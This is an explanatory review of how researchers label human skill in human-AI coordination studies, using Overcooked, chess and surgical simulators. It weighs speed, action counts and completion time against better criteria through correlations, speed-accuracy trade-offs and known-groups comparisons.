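# Speed, activity counts and completion time as measures of human skill in human-AI coordination research

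## Why coordination studies label people by skill, and how

In human-AI coordination, a person and an AI system work together on a task whose result depends on both. Researchers study it in video games, chess, medical diagnosis and office work. In a typical study, people do a task with one or more AI partners, a computer records what everyone does, and the researchers compare the results. Because people start with different levels of skill, the researchers often need to know how skilled each person is. They can ask the person, set a test or have an expert watch. They can also use the person's movement speed, number of actions or completion time, which the computer records anyway.

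Much of this research uses the game Overcooked-AI, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. At every time step, each player picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. For example, interacting with a counter might put an onion on it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, where they cook for 20 time steps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and serves it, and both players get 20 points.

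The two players share one score. The coordination they need depends on the kitchen. In Cramped Room, they mostly have to avoid bumping into each other, while in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone. Carroll and colleagues paired AI agents with 60 people recruited online and compared the scores. In most kitchens, agents trained only with other AI agents scored lower with people than an agent trained with a human model, which is an AI trained to imitate recorded human play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers that have since used Overcooked to study how AI agents cooperate with partners they have never met.

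### What researchers do with a skill label

The simplest use of skill labels is to sort participants in the analysis. An AI partner may help beginners but hinder strong players, and an average over all participants would hide both effects. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgment on tasks such as spotting skin cancer or deepfake videos. In one, the person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Separate judgment was more accurate than advice by 8 percentage points when the first person was in the weakest third of participants, but by only 1.9 points when that person was in the strongest third.

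Researchers also use labels to choose whom a participant plays against. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied hand-and-brain chess, in which one teammate names a type of piece and the other chooses the move. Each of their 21 players faced a computer opponent rated as close as possible to the player's own online rating, so that the game would be about equally hard for everyone. (The AI teammate, though, had a fixed strength of 1500, which made it far stronger than the weakest participant and far weaker than the strongest.)

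Researchers sometimes use the skill label to decide whose data to keep. Before training their human models, Carroll and colleagues removed pairs of people who earned less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. In Cramped Room the cut-off was 220 points, or eleven soups. This rule can discard a capable player along with a weak partner, and it kept the human models from learning from the weakest play. Other exclusion rules have little to do with skill. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), another Overcooked study, excluded people who scored below 80% on questions that check whether participants are following the instructions.

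The AI partner can also use the label to adapt its play to the person. Zhang and colleagues describe a moment in one kitchen when their agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and a pot further up contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, which helps only if the partner keeps bringing onions. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the fuller pot and get one soup cooking.

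In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that explicitly estimates what its partner can do. The agent generates many candidate lists of what the partner can and cannot do, simulates how the task would have gone under each, and favours the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. It then uses this estimate to plan the next task. They point out that ability is hard to infer from behaviour, because a person who always leaves bulky objects to a household robot may be unable to lift them or may just have chosen to divide the work that way.

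Skill labels also matter in studies without human participants. Training an AI agent can take millions of games, far more than human volunteers will play, so researchers build artificial partners and try to vary their skill. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a pool of 16 partners, with checkpoints (copies of an agent saved partway through training) to represent less skilled players.

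### The labels in use

The easiest way to label people by skill is to ask about their experience. Zhang and colleagues had 73 participants rate their familiarity with Overcooked from 1 (no experience) to 5 (very experienced). *CooT* (2025) reports only whether participants had played the commercial game before, which seven of the 36 had. Both questions concern exposure to the game, and someone can play for years without becoming good at it.

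A longer questionnaire can measure ability more closely. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals do a data-science task with an AI agent. They recruited five people from each of four occupations but judged that job titles described individuals too coarsely, so they instead used 28 self-ratings covering years of experience, confidence, and how often the person worked with and without AI in each of seven skill areas. This changed who counted as an expert. The eight people in the expert group included two product managers and one software engineer.

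Chess players already have a better skill label, their rating. Nargund and colleagues used each participant's Chess.com rating in blitz, a fast form of the game, and the ratings ran from 400 (a novice) to 2200 (an advanced club player). A rating reflects results from many games, so one lucky win hardly changes it. But it measures ordinary chess played alone, and most of these players had rarely tried hand-and-brain chess.

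Where no rating exists, researchers can test people without the AI, as some Overcooked researchers do by having people cook alone first. Berger and colleagues used five existing datasets in which the same people had judged cases both with and without AI advice, and split the people in each dataset into equal thirds by their unaided accuracy. These labels only rank people within their own sample, so a top-third dermatologist and a top-third spotter of deepfakes may not be equally skilled. The labels also partly reflect luck, since some people land in the bottom third after an unlucky run and would do better on a second try with or without AI help.

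Skill can also be estimated from the record of play. In *CHAOPT*, Bishop, Burgess and colleagues had nine novices play the commercial game Overcooked! 2, each with a skilled partner from the research team. They counted "productive chef actions", such as chopping an ingredient or serving a plate, and calculated how many seconds each action took. They also computed a "team expertise score" by dividing the points earned by the points required for the level's top award. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a simpler count, the number of dishes the human and the AI each delivered. The split between the two changed over repeated games while their total stayed about constant, so a person's delivery count could change without affecting the pair's result.

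Game logs reflect playing style as well as skill, and two equally strong players can have quite different styles. The review *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates rating systems, which infer ability from match results or early play, from methods that cluster logged behaviour into styles.

### Skill, performance and the checks on a measure

*Skill* is a person's lasting ability to do a kind of task well. *Performance* is the observed result of one attempt, which also depends on the task, the partner, effort and luck. A *proxy* is an easily recorded signal that researchers use in place of what they want to measure. A *criterion* is a better measure that is harder to obtain, which researchers use to check the proxy.

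The study by Ma and colleagues is a good example of how more skilled people can score lower on a performance measure. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, from data that never recorded who had left. The novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete than the experts' on average. Yet the experts scored 51% on questions about what they had built, against 22% for the novices, and their notebooks were somewhat more often valid. Using completeness as a proxy for skill would therefore have ranked the novices above the experts. With 20 participants and self-rated expertise, the study offers no more than a hint about how such tasks work, but it is plausible that the experts completed less because checking the AI's work takes time.

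Most evidence about proxies comes as a correlation coefficient, *r*. To compute it, a researcher calculates how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) each person is above or below the average on two measures, multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products across people. The result lies between −1 and 1. Zero means the measures have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

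One way to interpret a correlation, *r*, is by the share of people in the top half on one measure who are also in the top half on the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, that share is 50% when *r* is 0, 67% when it is 0.5, 82% when it is 0.84 and 100% when it is 1. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between people's solo ability and their ability to work with an AI, which corresponds to 61%. Solo ability is therefore only a modest help in predicting how well someone will work with an AI.

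A correlation also depends on the data it is computed over. Bishop and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between game score and productive actions, but this may be weaker support for counting actions than its size suggests. Both measures fell steadily from the first level to the third as the kitchens got harder, and the coefficient appears to pool all three levels, so much of it could come from differences between kitchens rather than between people. When they divided the score by each level's own standard to get the team expertise score, the result correlated with the raw score at only 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero in their sample.

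Four checks help to decide whether a measure deserves trust.

**Reliability** is consistency: the same person should get about the same value on a second occasion, or from a different set of questions. For questionnaires the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, with *k* questions whose average correlation with one another is *r̄*, it is

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

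Ma and colleagues' 28 expertise questions have an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, which gives an alpha of 0.97. Their four questions about trust in AI have almost the same average correlation, 0.55, but an alpha of only 0.82. A high alpha therefore partly reflects the number of questions. It can also occur when people consistently overrate themselves.

**A known-groups comparison** tests whether a measure separates people who are already known to differ in experience, such as surgeons and students. The method also works for qualities other than experience. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) tested two questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In three studies with 409 people, the ratings separated partners of better and worse cooperative quality. The check is easiest to pass when the groups are far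 apart, so a measure that distinguishes surgeons from first-year students may still be useless for ranking the surgeons.

**Agreement with a criterion** is more demanding, and it requires a sound criterion. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a partner's training stage from the internal activity of their AI agent, then applied it while the agent played with people. The people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most Overcooked experience on average, though the researchers describe the match as loose. Because the criterion was a single self-rating of familiarity, it is unclear whether the classifier or the self-rating is responsible for the loose match.

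**Discriminant validity** means that a measure does not follow something it is supposed to be distinct from. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. To measure conventions, the study calculates how far players' moves depart from a literal prediction. This gap is a poor guide to skill because better players do not reliably have a larger one. An artificial player averaged 24.16 points against 18.52 for the human games, but the humans had the larger gap, 26.2 percentage points against 21.7. The self-ratings of Ma and colleagues show weaker discriminant validity. Expertise correlated at 0.51 with trust in AI, so a difference between their experts and novices could partly be a difference in trust.

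### Why cheap signals are attractive

Good criteria take a lot of time and work to apply. Each participant in the study by Ma and colleagues took part in a two-hour session with a researcher present. Even with an AI model drafting the grades, two graders with data-science experience then had to verify 160 scores, and they corrected 15 of the drafts. By contrast, a game can record play as it happens. In the Overcooked study of AI explanations, each person played four 80-second sessions at ten frames per second, or 3,200 frames in total. A researcher with a log of those frames can count moves, pauses and deliveries within seconds of the end of play, without hiring a rater or asking the player anything.

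Measuring skill quickly matters most when an AI partner has to adapt during the task. A 200-step episode in *CooT* lasts about 40 seconds, so an expert's rating would arrive too late, but signals from the task itself can be used in time. Nargund and colleagues computed such signals once a second while a chess player was thinking, using only what had happened up to that moment, to predict when the player would switch roles. Logged signals also don't depend on people's memory or modesty, and the same rule applies to every participant. They may be the only affordable option for a researcher running hundreds of short games online.

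How good such a signal has to be depends on its use. If speed correlates at 0.5 with a sound criterion of skill, and a researcher splits 100 players into a faster and a slower half, the halves will differ in real skill by about 0.8 standard deviations, assuming normal distributions. That is enough to compare how the two groups work with an AI partner, even though about one player in three will be in the wrong half. Those errors make a difference between the groups harder to detect, which a larger sample can partly offset. But a larger sample doesn't help if an AI partner gives the easy jobs to everyone in the slower half, because adding players doesn't correct any individual's label.

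## Does working faster mean being more skilled?

People usually get faster with practice, so it is natural to take a fast person for a skilled one. Suppose two people play the same Overcooked kitchen, and one takes 40 seconds to serve a soup while the other takes 60. A researcher who concludes that the first person is the better cook has assumed five things:

1. Both people face the same task.
2. They accept the same rate of error.
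3. They try equally hard.
4. The time is their own, and none of it went on waiting for a pot or a partner.
5. At this level of difficulty, more skilled people finish sooner.

If any of these five is false, the 20-second gap may have another cause. A few invented examples show that each can be false in a cooperative game.

Partners often split the work, so they no longer face the same task. Suppose one cook carries onions to the pot from a crate next to it, which takes four seconds a trip, while the other carries soups across the room, which takes twelve. The first cook looks three times as fast in the log, but if they swapped jobs, the second would look faster. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) gives a simpler example. One person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, and another adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second person took longer but had more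 adding to do, and may well have worked faster.

Players also differ in how many mistakes they will accept. One might check every order before serving, while another serves whatever is ready. The careful player may well be slower, even if the two are equally skilled.

Low effort can make a person look either slow or fast. A bored player dawdles in a kitchen session of fixed length but may rush through a task that ends when the player decides it is done. Rushing may have affected the Survey of Adult Skills, an international test of literacy and numeracy with no time limit. The OECD's *Timing indicators in the Survey of Adult Skills* reports that people with at most a primary education finished about four minutes sooner than people with degrees, but left the most questions unanswered (9%). Effort may not fully explain the difference in time, because the survey gave people who were doing well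 harder questions, which can take longer.

A log of completion times also includes time that the player could do nothing about. A soup takes just as long to boil for a good cook as for a bad one. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the cook beside the pot may also have to stand still until the partner passes an onion across. If a researcher pairs a quick player with a slow partner, the quick player's times get worse. (An AI partner that takes over some of the work has the opposite effect.)

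Finally, skilled players sometimes take longer because they are skilled. In a kitchen with two half-filled pots, an experienced player holding an onion might wait two seconds to see which pot the partner is heading for, and then go to the other. A beginner who doesn't consider the partner's plans walks straight to the nearest pot and sometimes finds it full. If the researcher measures skill by the time from picking up an onion to reaching a pot, the beginner will appear more skilled.

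### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Almost anyone can work faster by accepting more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose cook A makes 10 dishes a minute and spoils 40% of them, while cook B makes 8 and spoils 5%. A is faster, but B produces more good dishes, 7.6 a minute compared with A's 6. If A slowed down to 8 dishes a minute and spoiled only 10%, A would produce 7.2 good dishes a minute, which is more than before but still fewer than B.

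| | Dishes a minute | Share spoiled | Good dishes a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook A, rushing | 10 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Cook B | 8 | 5% | 7.6 |
| Cook A, slowing down | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |

A's measured speed has dropped by a fifth and A's output of good dishes has risen by a fifth, but A is exactly as skilled as before. A had to slow down before we could tell which cook is better, because the original figures didn't include how many dishes A would spoil at a slower pace. At 8 dishes a minute, B makes 7.6 good dishes and A makes 7.2, but if A had spoiled only 2% at that pace, A would have made 7.84 and come out ahead.

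Counting only the good dishes is better than counting all of them, but the count still depends on the pace a person chooses, which depends on the rules of the game. If each good dish earned a point and each spoiled dish lost one, A would net 2 points a minute by rushing and 6.4 by slowing down. A would have a good reason to slow down, and would look slower than in a game without the penalty.

Van der Linden describes the trade-off between speed and accuracy with a curve for each person, showing the best accuracy they can reach at each speed. The curve falls as speed rises, and a more able person has a higher curve. People taking a test settle on one point of their own curve, depending on how they understand the instructions, how tight the time limit seems and how they like to work. An unmotivated person can also perform below their curve. So test scores rank people correctly by ability only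 if they all worked at the same speed.

In data that van der Linden reprints from a college test of quantitative and scientific proficiency, one student got 7 of the first 15 questions right in 347 seconds, and another got 8 right in 669 seconds. The second student may be more able and also more careful, or may be less able and have made up for it by working slowly. We can't tell which from these totals, because neither student tried the test at the other's pace.

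### A model with separate speed and ability

To deal with accuracy and time together, van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, proposed a statistical model with one equation for each. In a simple form, the equation for accuracy is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the task. Only the difference between them matters. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. (The full model uses a slightly different curve and also allows for guessing.) The equation for time is

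ln T = β − τ + ε.

Here ln T is the logarithm of the time taken, β is how much time the task requires, τ is the person's speed and ε is random noise. Because the scale is logarithmic, raising τ by 0.69 halves the expected time and raising β by 0.69 doubles it. If the longer of the two sums above involves twice as much work as the shorter, 13 seconds on it is equivalent to 6.5 seconds on the shorter sum, so the person who took 13 seconds was faster than the person who took 9.

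The two students' results clearly show time demand. They worked independently, but their times on the 15 questions correlate at 0.86, and both spent longest on the tenth question and second longest on the seventh. With results from many people on overlapping sets of tasks, a researcher can estimate how long each task tends to take, and then how quick each person is after adjusting for the tasks they did. This could let the researcher compare cooks who did different jobs in a kitchen, as long as enough other people had done both jobs. A cook's estimated speed would still be affected by time spent waiting for a partner.

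The model also estimates the correlation between ability and speed across people. This correlation can be negative, or it can be positive (abler people tend to work faster) even though every individual loses accuracy by speeding up. If 100 cooks have identical skill and differ only in how much they hurry, the fast ones spoil more dishes, so the correlation is negative. If the cooks are equally careful but differ in how much they have practised, the practised ones are both faster and more accurate, so the correlation is positive. People in a real group differ in both ways, and the sign depends on which kind of difference is larger.

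The model can correct for differences between tasks but not for differences in caution, because it estimates a person's ability at the pace they happened to choose. It would therefore give cook A a lower ability when rushing than when working slowly, even though A's skill is the same.

It also assumes that people keep a steady pace, which seems doubtful when players are still learning a game's controls. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes later versions that relax this assumption, including one that lets speed change during a test. Other versions are designed to identify guessing or disengagement.

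Raw times can mislead even when speed and ability are unrelated. In an earlier study that van der Linden describes, a computerised test gave harder questions to people who were doing well. Ability and speed were uncorrelated in the model, but more able people still spent substantially longer on the test because harder questions required more time (the correlation between difficulty and time required was 0.65). The same could happen in a cooperative game if the stronger player in each pair takes on the harder jobs.

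### When taking longer goes with better results

Whether a longer time is a good or a bad sign also depends on the task. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) examined this in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* with 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in Germany. They worked on a laptop at home, without a time limit, during a trial run of the Survey of Adult Skills. One of the 49 reading tasks was to find the latest time that children should arrive at a preschool, using the preschool's list of rules. The 18 problem-solving tasks used simulated software, such as a web browser in which people had to find job sites that met certain conditions.

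The researchers examined how the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) varied with the logarithm of the time a person took. The coefficient was −0.61 in reading, where people who took longer were less likely to be right, and +0.56 in problem solving, where they were more likely to be right. An average person had a 65% chance of success on an average reading task and a 33% chance on an average problem-solving task. With one extra unit on the logarithmic time scale, those chances would be about 50% and 46%.

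Goldhammer and colleagues favour an explanation based on the distinction between automatic and controlled thinking. Skilled readers recognise words quickly and without effort, so someone who takes a long time over an easy text is probably having trouble. But solving an unfamiliar problem requires deliberate steps, and people who skip some of them finish early and get it wrong.

As this explanation implies, the effect of time depended on how hard the task was for the person doing it. In both domains, longer times were a better sign on hard tasks than on easy ones, and for less skilled people than for more skilled ones. The table gives coefficients from a model that allows for both task difficulty and skill, in which the average for reading is −0.69.

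| | Reading | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| Skilled person, easy task | −1.90 | −0.62 |
| Less skilled person, hard task | +0.55 | +1.69 |

The sign changes within each column. Even in problem solving, skilled people tended to do better on easy tasks when they finished quickly. Goldhammer and colleagues report that Neubauer found a similar pattern in 1990 with reasoning puzzles made of shapes. People who took longer did worse on the easy puzzles, about the same on the medium ones and better on the hard ones.

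In the job-search task, people started from a page of search results that linked to five websites and had to bookmark the two that asked for neither a fee nor registration. Among 182 people, total time had no clear relation to success, but time on certain pages did. People who spent longer on the two correct sites were more likely to succeed (a coefficient of +0.96), while people who spent longer on the search results were less likely to (−1.78). Time on the three wrong sites made no clear difference. The successful people seem to have moved on quickly from the search results and read the correct sites carefully.

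Later work on schoolchildren supports this. In *For skilled comprehenders digital reading is a routine task*, Naumann, Brandhuber and colleagues (2025) analysed how 15-year-olds moved between web pages in PISA, an international school assessment. Cain's commentary on this and related studies, *Individual differences in learning from digital texts*, reports that better readers were better at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones and spent more time on the relevant pages when the question was harder. In *Adolescents’ comprehension of single vs. multiple digital sources*, Tiffin-Richards, Gubbels and colleagues (2026) used PISA data from 341,591 students in 44 countries and found that longer times went with better comprehension, especially when students had to combine several sources.

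None of these studies assigned people to work fast or slowly, so they can't show that taking longer caused the better results. A motivated person may both take longer and think harder. Quick failures could also come from people giving up on hard problems. In the countries where adults took all three parts of the Survey of Adult Skills, they left 23% of the problem-solving tasks unanswered, compared with 5% of the literacy tasks.

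### Are faster people better overall?

The coefficients in the 2014 study describe how time relates to success on a task after allowing for each person's overall skill. They don't directly show whether faster people are more skilled in general, which is what a researcher who labels players by speed wants to know.

*Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* (Engelhardt and Goldhammer, 2019) estimated speed and ability as separate traits in 1,588 people from a follow-up to the German survey. In reading, the two were almost unrelated, with a coefficient (−0.08) too small to distinguish from zero. On number series, where people fill in the missing number in a sequence, faster people were somewhat better (0.27). The 2014 results would have suggested the reverse, since reading is more routine than working out number patterns. So it isn't safe to assume that faster people are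 more skilled just because a task seems routine.

The study's main aim was to use time as evidence about what a test measures. If reading tasks depend on recognising words, people who recognise words automatically should read fast without losing accuracy. Speed should therefore be a better sign of reading ability among those people than among others. The researchers measured word recognition with a test in which people pick the one real word from a group of five. The prediction held, though the effect was small. The coefficients imply a slope of about +0.08 between speed and ability for people one standard deviation above average in word recognition, and about −0.16 for people one standard deviation below.

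They then repeated the analysis with perceptual speed, measured by how many symbols people could convert into digits in 90 seconds. Speed was a better sign of ability on number series among people with high perceptual speed, but not in reading. This suggests that two players in a game can be equally fast for different reasons. One may have mastered the controls so well that the basic moves have become automatic, while the other may not be paying much attention.

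*Controlling speed in component skills of reading* (Goldhammer, Kroehne and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 888 students aged about 15 or 16. The students had to tell real words from invented ones and true sentences from false ones. They first worked at their own pace, then did similar items under a strict time limit that made everyone work at the same pace. Each word appeared for about three quarters of a second, and students had 0.3 seconds to answer after a beep. The researchers checked how well each measure predicted scores on a separate reading comprehension test.

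| Measure from the word and sentence tests | Variance in reading comprehension explained |
|---|---|
| Speed at own pace | 0.6% |
| Accuracy at own pace | 36% |
| Speed and accuracy at own pace, together | 45% |
| Accuracy at a fixed pace | 55% |

Speed by itself was nearly useless as a measure of reading skill, but it helped once the researchers also took accuracy into account. When students worked at their own pace, the faster ones tended to be less accurate, so a fast time could reflect either good reading or haste. Among equally accurate students, the faster ones tended to be better readers.

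Only 66% of the answers to words and 58% of the answers to sentences came within the permitted time window, and the students always did the fixed-pace version second, after they had practised. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.6% and 55%. A cooking game could use the same method by having a conveyor belt bring ingredients to every player at the same rate, and recording how many each player handles correctly.

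### Where speed is a fair sign of skill

One defense of speed measures is that much of what people do in a game is routine, and speed is informative about skill at routine tasks. This seems right, though it applies only to the routine parts of play.

When nearly everyone gets a task right, accuracy can't distinguish between people, and time may be the only difference left. For example, children's reading accuracy approaches perfection during primary school, while their reading speed keeps rising for years. Goldhammer and colleagues treat both time and the result as indicators of competence on tasks that people can do largely automatically. Engelhardt and Goldhammer also cite some evidence from chess. In one study, experts were four times as fast as novices on a visual chess task, and the experts' times correlated with their ratings.

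It is hard to tell which parts of a task are routine. A researcher could start with the rules of the game, because people can make a skill automatic only if the steps stay the same each time. Carrying an onion along a clear path to an empty pot meets this condition, but choosing between two pots doesn't, because the right choice depends on what the partner is doing.

The researcher could then check the choice against data:

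- Nearly all players should complete the step correctly, so that haste has little room to hide in the error rate.
- Failed attempts should take longer than successful ones. If quick attempts fail more often, players are probably trading accuracy for speed.
- Times should fall with practice and then level off, while errors stay rare.
- When the researcher asks players to hurry a little, their errors should hardly increase.

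For a step that passes, the researcher can limit timing to periods when the path is clear and the ingredients are within reach, and compare trips of the same length. Quick times may still partly reflect age or familiarity with the controls, so the result is worth checking against a better measure of skill. In the Survey of Adult Skills, people aged 16 to 25 took an average of 39 minutes on the whole test, while those aged 55 to 65 took almost 50 minutes.

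Speed on routine steps may also reveal little about the rest of the game. Engelhardt and Goldhammer tried to describe each person's speed on number series with a single number, but the model fitted badly until they allowed for extra links among the easy items and among the hard ones. Some people seem to be quick on easy problems but not equally quick on hard ones. Similarly, a player who carries onions quickly may be slow to work out what a partner is about to do, and coordination researchers usually care about that second ability.

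## How well completion time separates novices from experts

Much of the evidence on completion time comes from surgical simulators, on which doctors practise procedures without a patient. Before recommending a simulator for training, researchers usually run a known-groups comparison to see whether experienced surgeons finish faster than students. Simulators suit this comparison well because surgeons can count their past operations, everyone does the same task, and timing starts and stops at the same points.

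Simulators are an easier test of completion time than cooperative games, because a person on a simulator usually works without a partner. If completion time ranks people poorly on a simulator, it is unlikely to do better in a cooperative game. Ranking them well on a simulator doesn't show that it would also work in a game, because finding a landmark in a model knee doesn't require guessing what a partner will do next. The simulator studies are most useful to coordination researchers for what they show about the effects of practice, failed attempts and the choice of groups, which can cause problems wherever people are timed.

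### Where experts were clearly faster

Lim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a high‐fidelity simulator for diagnostic knee arthroscopy training*, tested 81 people on a model knee. Arthroscopy is keyhole surgery on a joint. Participants used a camera to find nine landmarks inside the knee. The 41 novices had never done an arthroscopy, the 20 intermediates had done 1 to 59, and the 20 experts had done at least 60. On the first trial, the median completion time was 292 seconds for novices, 200 for intermediates and 90 for experts.

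Novices' and experts' completion times hardly overlapped. The middle half of the novices took 238 to 390 seconds, and the middle half of the experts took 55 to 109. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen expert would finish faster than a randomly chosen novice about 98% of the time, while an intermediate would do so only about 72% of the time.

Experts were also much faster than novices in Deravi, Behrens and colleagues (2026), *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks*. Five surgeons, who had each performed more than 250 robotic operations, took an average of 12 minutes to complete six virtual tasks such as cutting, stitching and tying knots. Sixteen medical students took an average of 33 minutes. The students were slower on every task by at least 1.2 standard deviations. However, the surgeons warmed up before the researchers timed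 them, while the students' times came from their first attempts.

### Where they were not

Other simulators have produced no clear difference. Gomes, Trindade and colleagues (2023), in *Objective structured assessment ultrasound skill scale for hyomental distance competence*, timed people using ultrasound to measure the distance from the chin to a bone in the neck. Five novices averaged 90.4 seconds, five intermediates 84.2 and five experts 82.6. The *p*-value, the probability of gaps at least this large if the groups didn't really differ, was 0.877.

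Marinescu, Roche and colleagues (2026), in *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, timed surgeons exposing blood vessels, a step in breast reconstruction, in a synthetic chest. Five novices averaged 15.8 minutes and five experts 13.8, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.614). The abstract still lists the faster expert time as support for the model's validity.

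Neither result is strong evidence against completion time, because the studies were so small. A study with five people in each group has only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. The vessel study's results are consistent with both no expert advantage and a very large one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from experts being 6.9 minutes slower to 10.9 minutes faster. An advantage of 10.9 minutes would be 69% of the novices' average time, the same proportion by which experts beat novices in the arthroscopy study.

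In the ultrasound study, the experts may not have been better at the task than the novices, in which case they shouldn't have come first on a good measure of performance. All 15 people had attended a lecture and three hours of individual practice two weeks earlier, which may have brought the novices up to the experts' level. Raters who watched the videos without knowing who was experienced gave the novices higher marks than the experts. Gomes and colleagues suggest that the experts were less committed to the study, and that people may have misjudged their own experience when they reported it.

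*Feasibility, usability, and validity assessment of a novel plug-and-play virtual endoscopy simulator* (Hohlstein, Hollenbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 310 people at two medical congresses, who used a replica endoscope handle to steer through a virtual gut and touch a series of spheres. The median time was 85.4 seconds for the 114 novices, 55.0 for the 49 beginners and 47.4 for the 147 experienced doctors. Novices were clearly slower than both other groups. The difference between beginners and experienced doctors wasn't statistically significant, although the median beginner had done 25 examinations of the upper digestive tract and the median experienced doctor had done 2,500.

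The experienced doctors were older than the beginners (median age 41 versus 33), which may have hidden some of their advantage. The game may also have been too simple to require most of what a doctor learns over 2,500 examinations, and only 37% of the experienced doctors found it realistic.

Across all participants, completion time correlated at −0.26 with years of experience and between −0.39 and −0.42 with the number of procedures performed. Hohlstein and colleagues call these correlations moderate to strong. That seems too strong, because if the measures followed bell curves, only about six in ten of the more experienced half would also be in the faster half. The correlations would probably be weaker among people who had done at least a few procedures, since the full sample includes the novices, most of whom had no experience.

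### Practice on the device

A person's completion time on their first simulator attempt depends partly on surgical skill and partly on how quickly they get used to the device. In the arthroscopy study, people could repeat the task up to five times. The table gives the median time in seconds, with the number of people who completed each trial in brackets.

| Trial | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
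|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 (41) | 200 (20) | 90 (20) |
| 2 | 283 (37) | 127 (20) | 61 (20) |
| 3 | 280 (31) | 114 (17) | 58 (20) |
| 4 | 86 (14) | 87 (14) | 58 (20) |
| 5 | 73 (6) | 78 (9) | 49 (20) |

By the fifth trial the novices' median was 73 seconds, faster than the experts' first attempt. Only six of the 41 novices completed that trial, so the result doesn't show that five attempts turn a novice into an expert. Lim and colleagues attribute the narrowing gap to slower people dropping out. The novices' median barely changed over three trials, then fell from 280 to 86 seconds as their number fell from 31 to 14.

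Dropout can't explain all of the novices' improvement, though. Only about eight novices took less than 206 seconds on the third trial, while about ten took less than 113 on the fourth, so at least a couple of them must have cut their times by almost half or more. The experts' median time also fell by a third between the first and second trials, and none of them dropped out. Some of the robotic surgeons' lead over the students may therefore have come from their warm-up.

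A study without dropout gives a clearer estimate of the effect of practice. In *Development and preliminary evaluation of a camera-assisted endovascular simulator*, Andrade, Lopes and colleagues (2026) had 15 medical students and five vascular surgeons guide wires and tubes through a transparent model of the aorta. The students did five exercises, practised freely for 30 minutes and then repeated the exercises. On the easiest exercise, pushing a wire up to the chest, the students' average time fell from 44 to 21.7 seconds, almost the same as the surgeons' first-attempt average of 22.2 seconds.

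On the other four exercises, the students improved but stayed well behind the surgeons. For example, their time to steer a tube into an artery in the pelvis fell from 229 to 84 seconds, but the surgeons had needed 38 on their first attempt. The students' total time for all five exercises fell from about 1,201 seconds to 661, and the surgeons' from 327 to 292, so half an hour of practice removed more than half of the gap.

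A gap in completion time means little unless we know how much practice each person has had on that task. In an Overcooked study, someone who has played similar games will have a head start on the controls, and a researcher who times the first round may mistake this for skill at cooperation. Giving everyone several practice rounds and discarding those times would help. The researcher can then check whether times have levelled off, using only people who completed every round.

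### Experts and beginners are easy to tell apart

A known-groups comparison between people at opposite ends of a range can make a mediocre measure look excellent. Suppose speed and skill correlate at 0.4 in a large population, and both follow a bell curve. The average speeds of the most skilled tenth and the least skilled tenth will differ by 1.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The correlation across these two groups combined will be about 0.62, but within the most skilled tenth alone it will be only about 0.18.

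| People in the sample | Correlation between speed and skill |
|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.40 |
| Top and bottom tenths combined | 0.62 |
| Top tenth only | 0.18 |

The relation between speed and skill is the same in all three rows, but the correlations differ because skill varies more in some samples than in others. Skill accounts for much of the variation in completion times when people differ greatly in skill, but other factors, such as caution, age and luck, account for most of it when people are about equally skilled.

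The simulator studies fit this pattern. The arthroscopy times separated experts from novices almost perfectly, but intermediates from novices much less well. The endoscopy times didn't clearly separate beginners from experienced doctors. Task difficulty also matters. Lim and colleagues note that once people can find all nine landmarks about as fast as the task allows, their times can reflect little further gain in skill.

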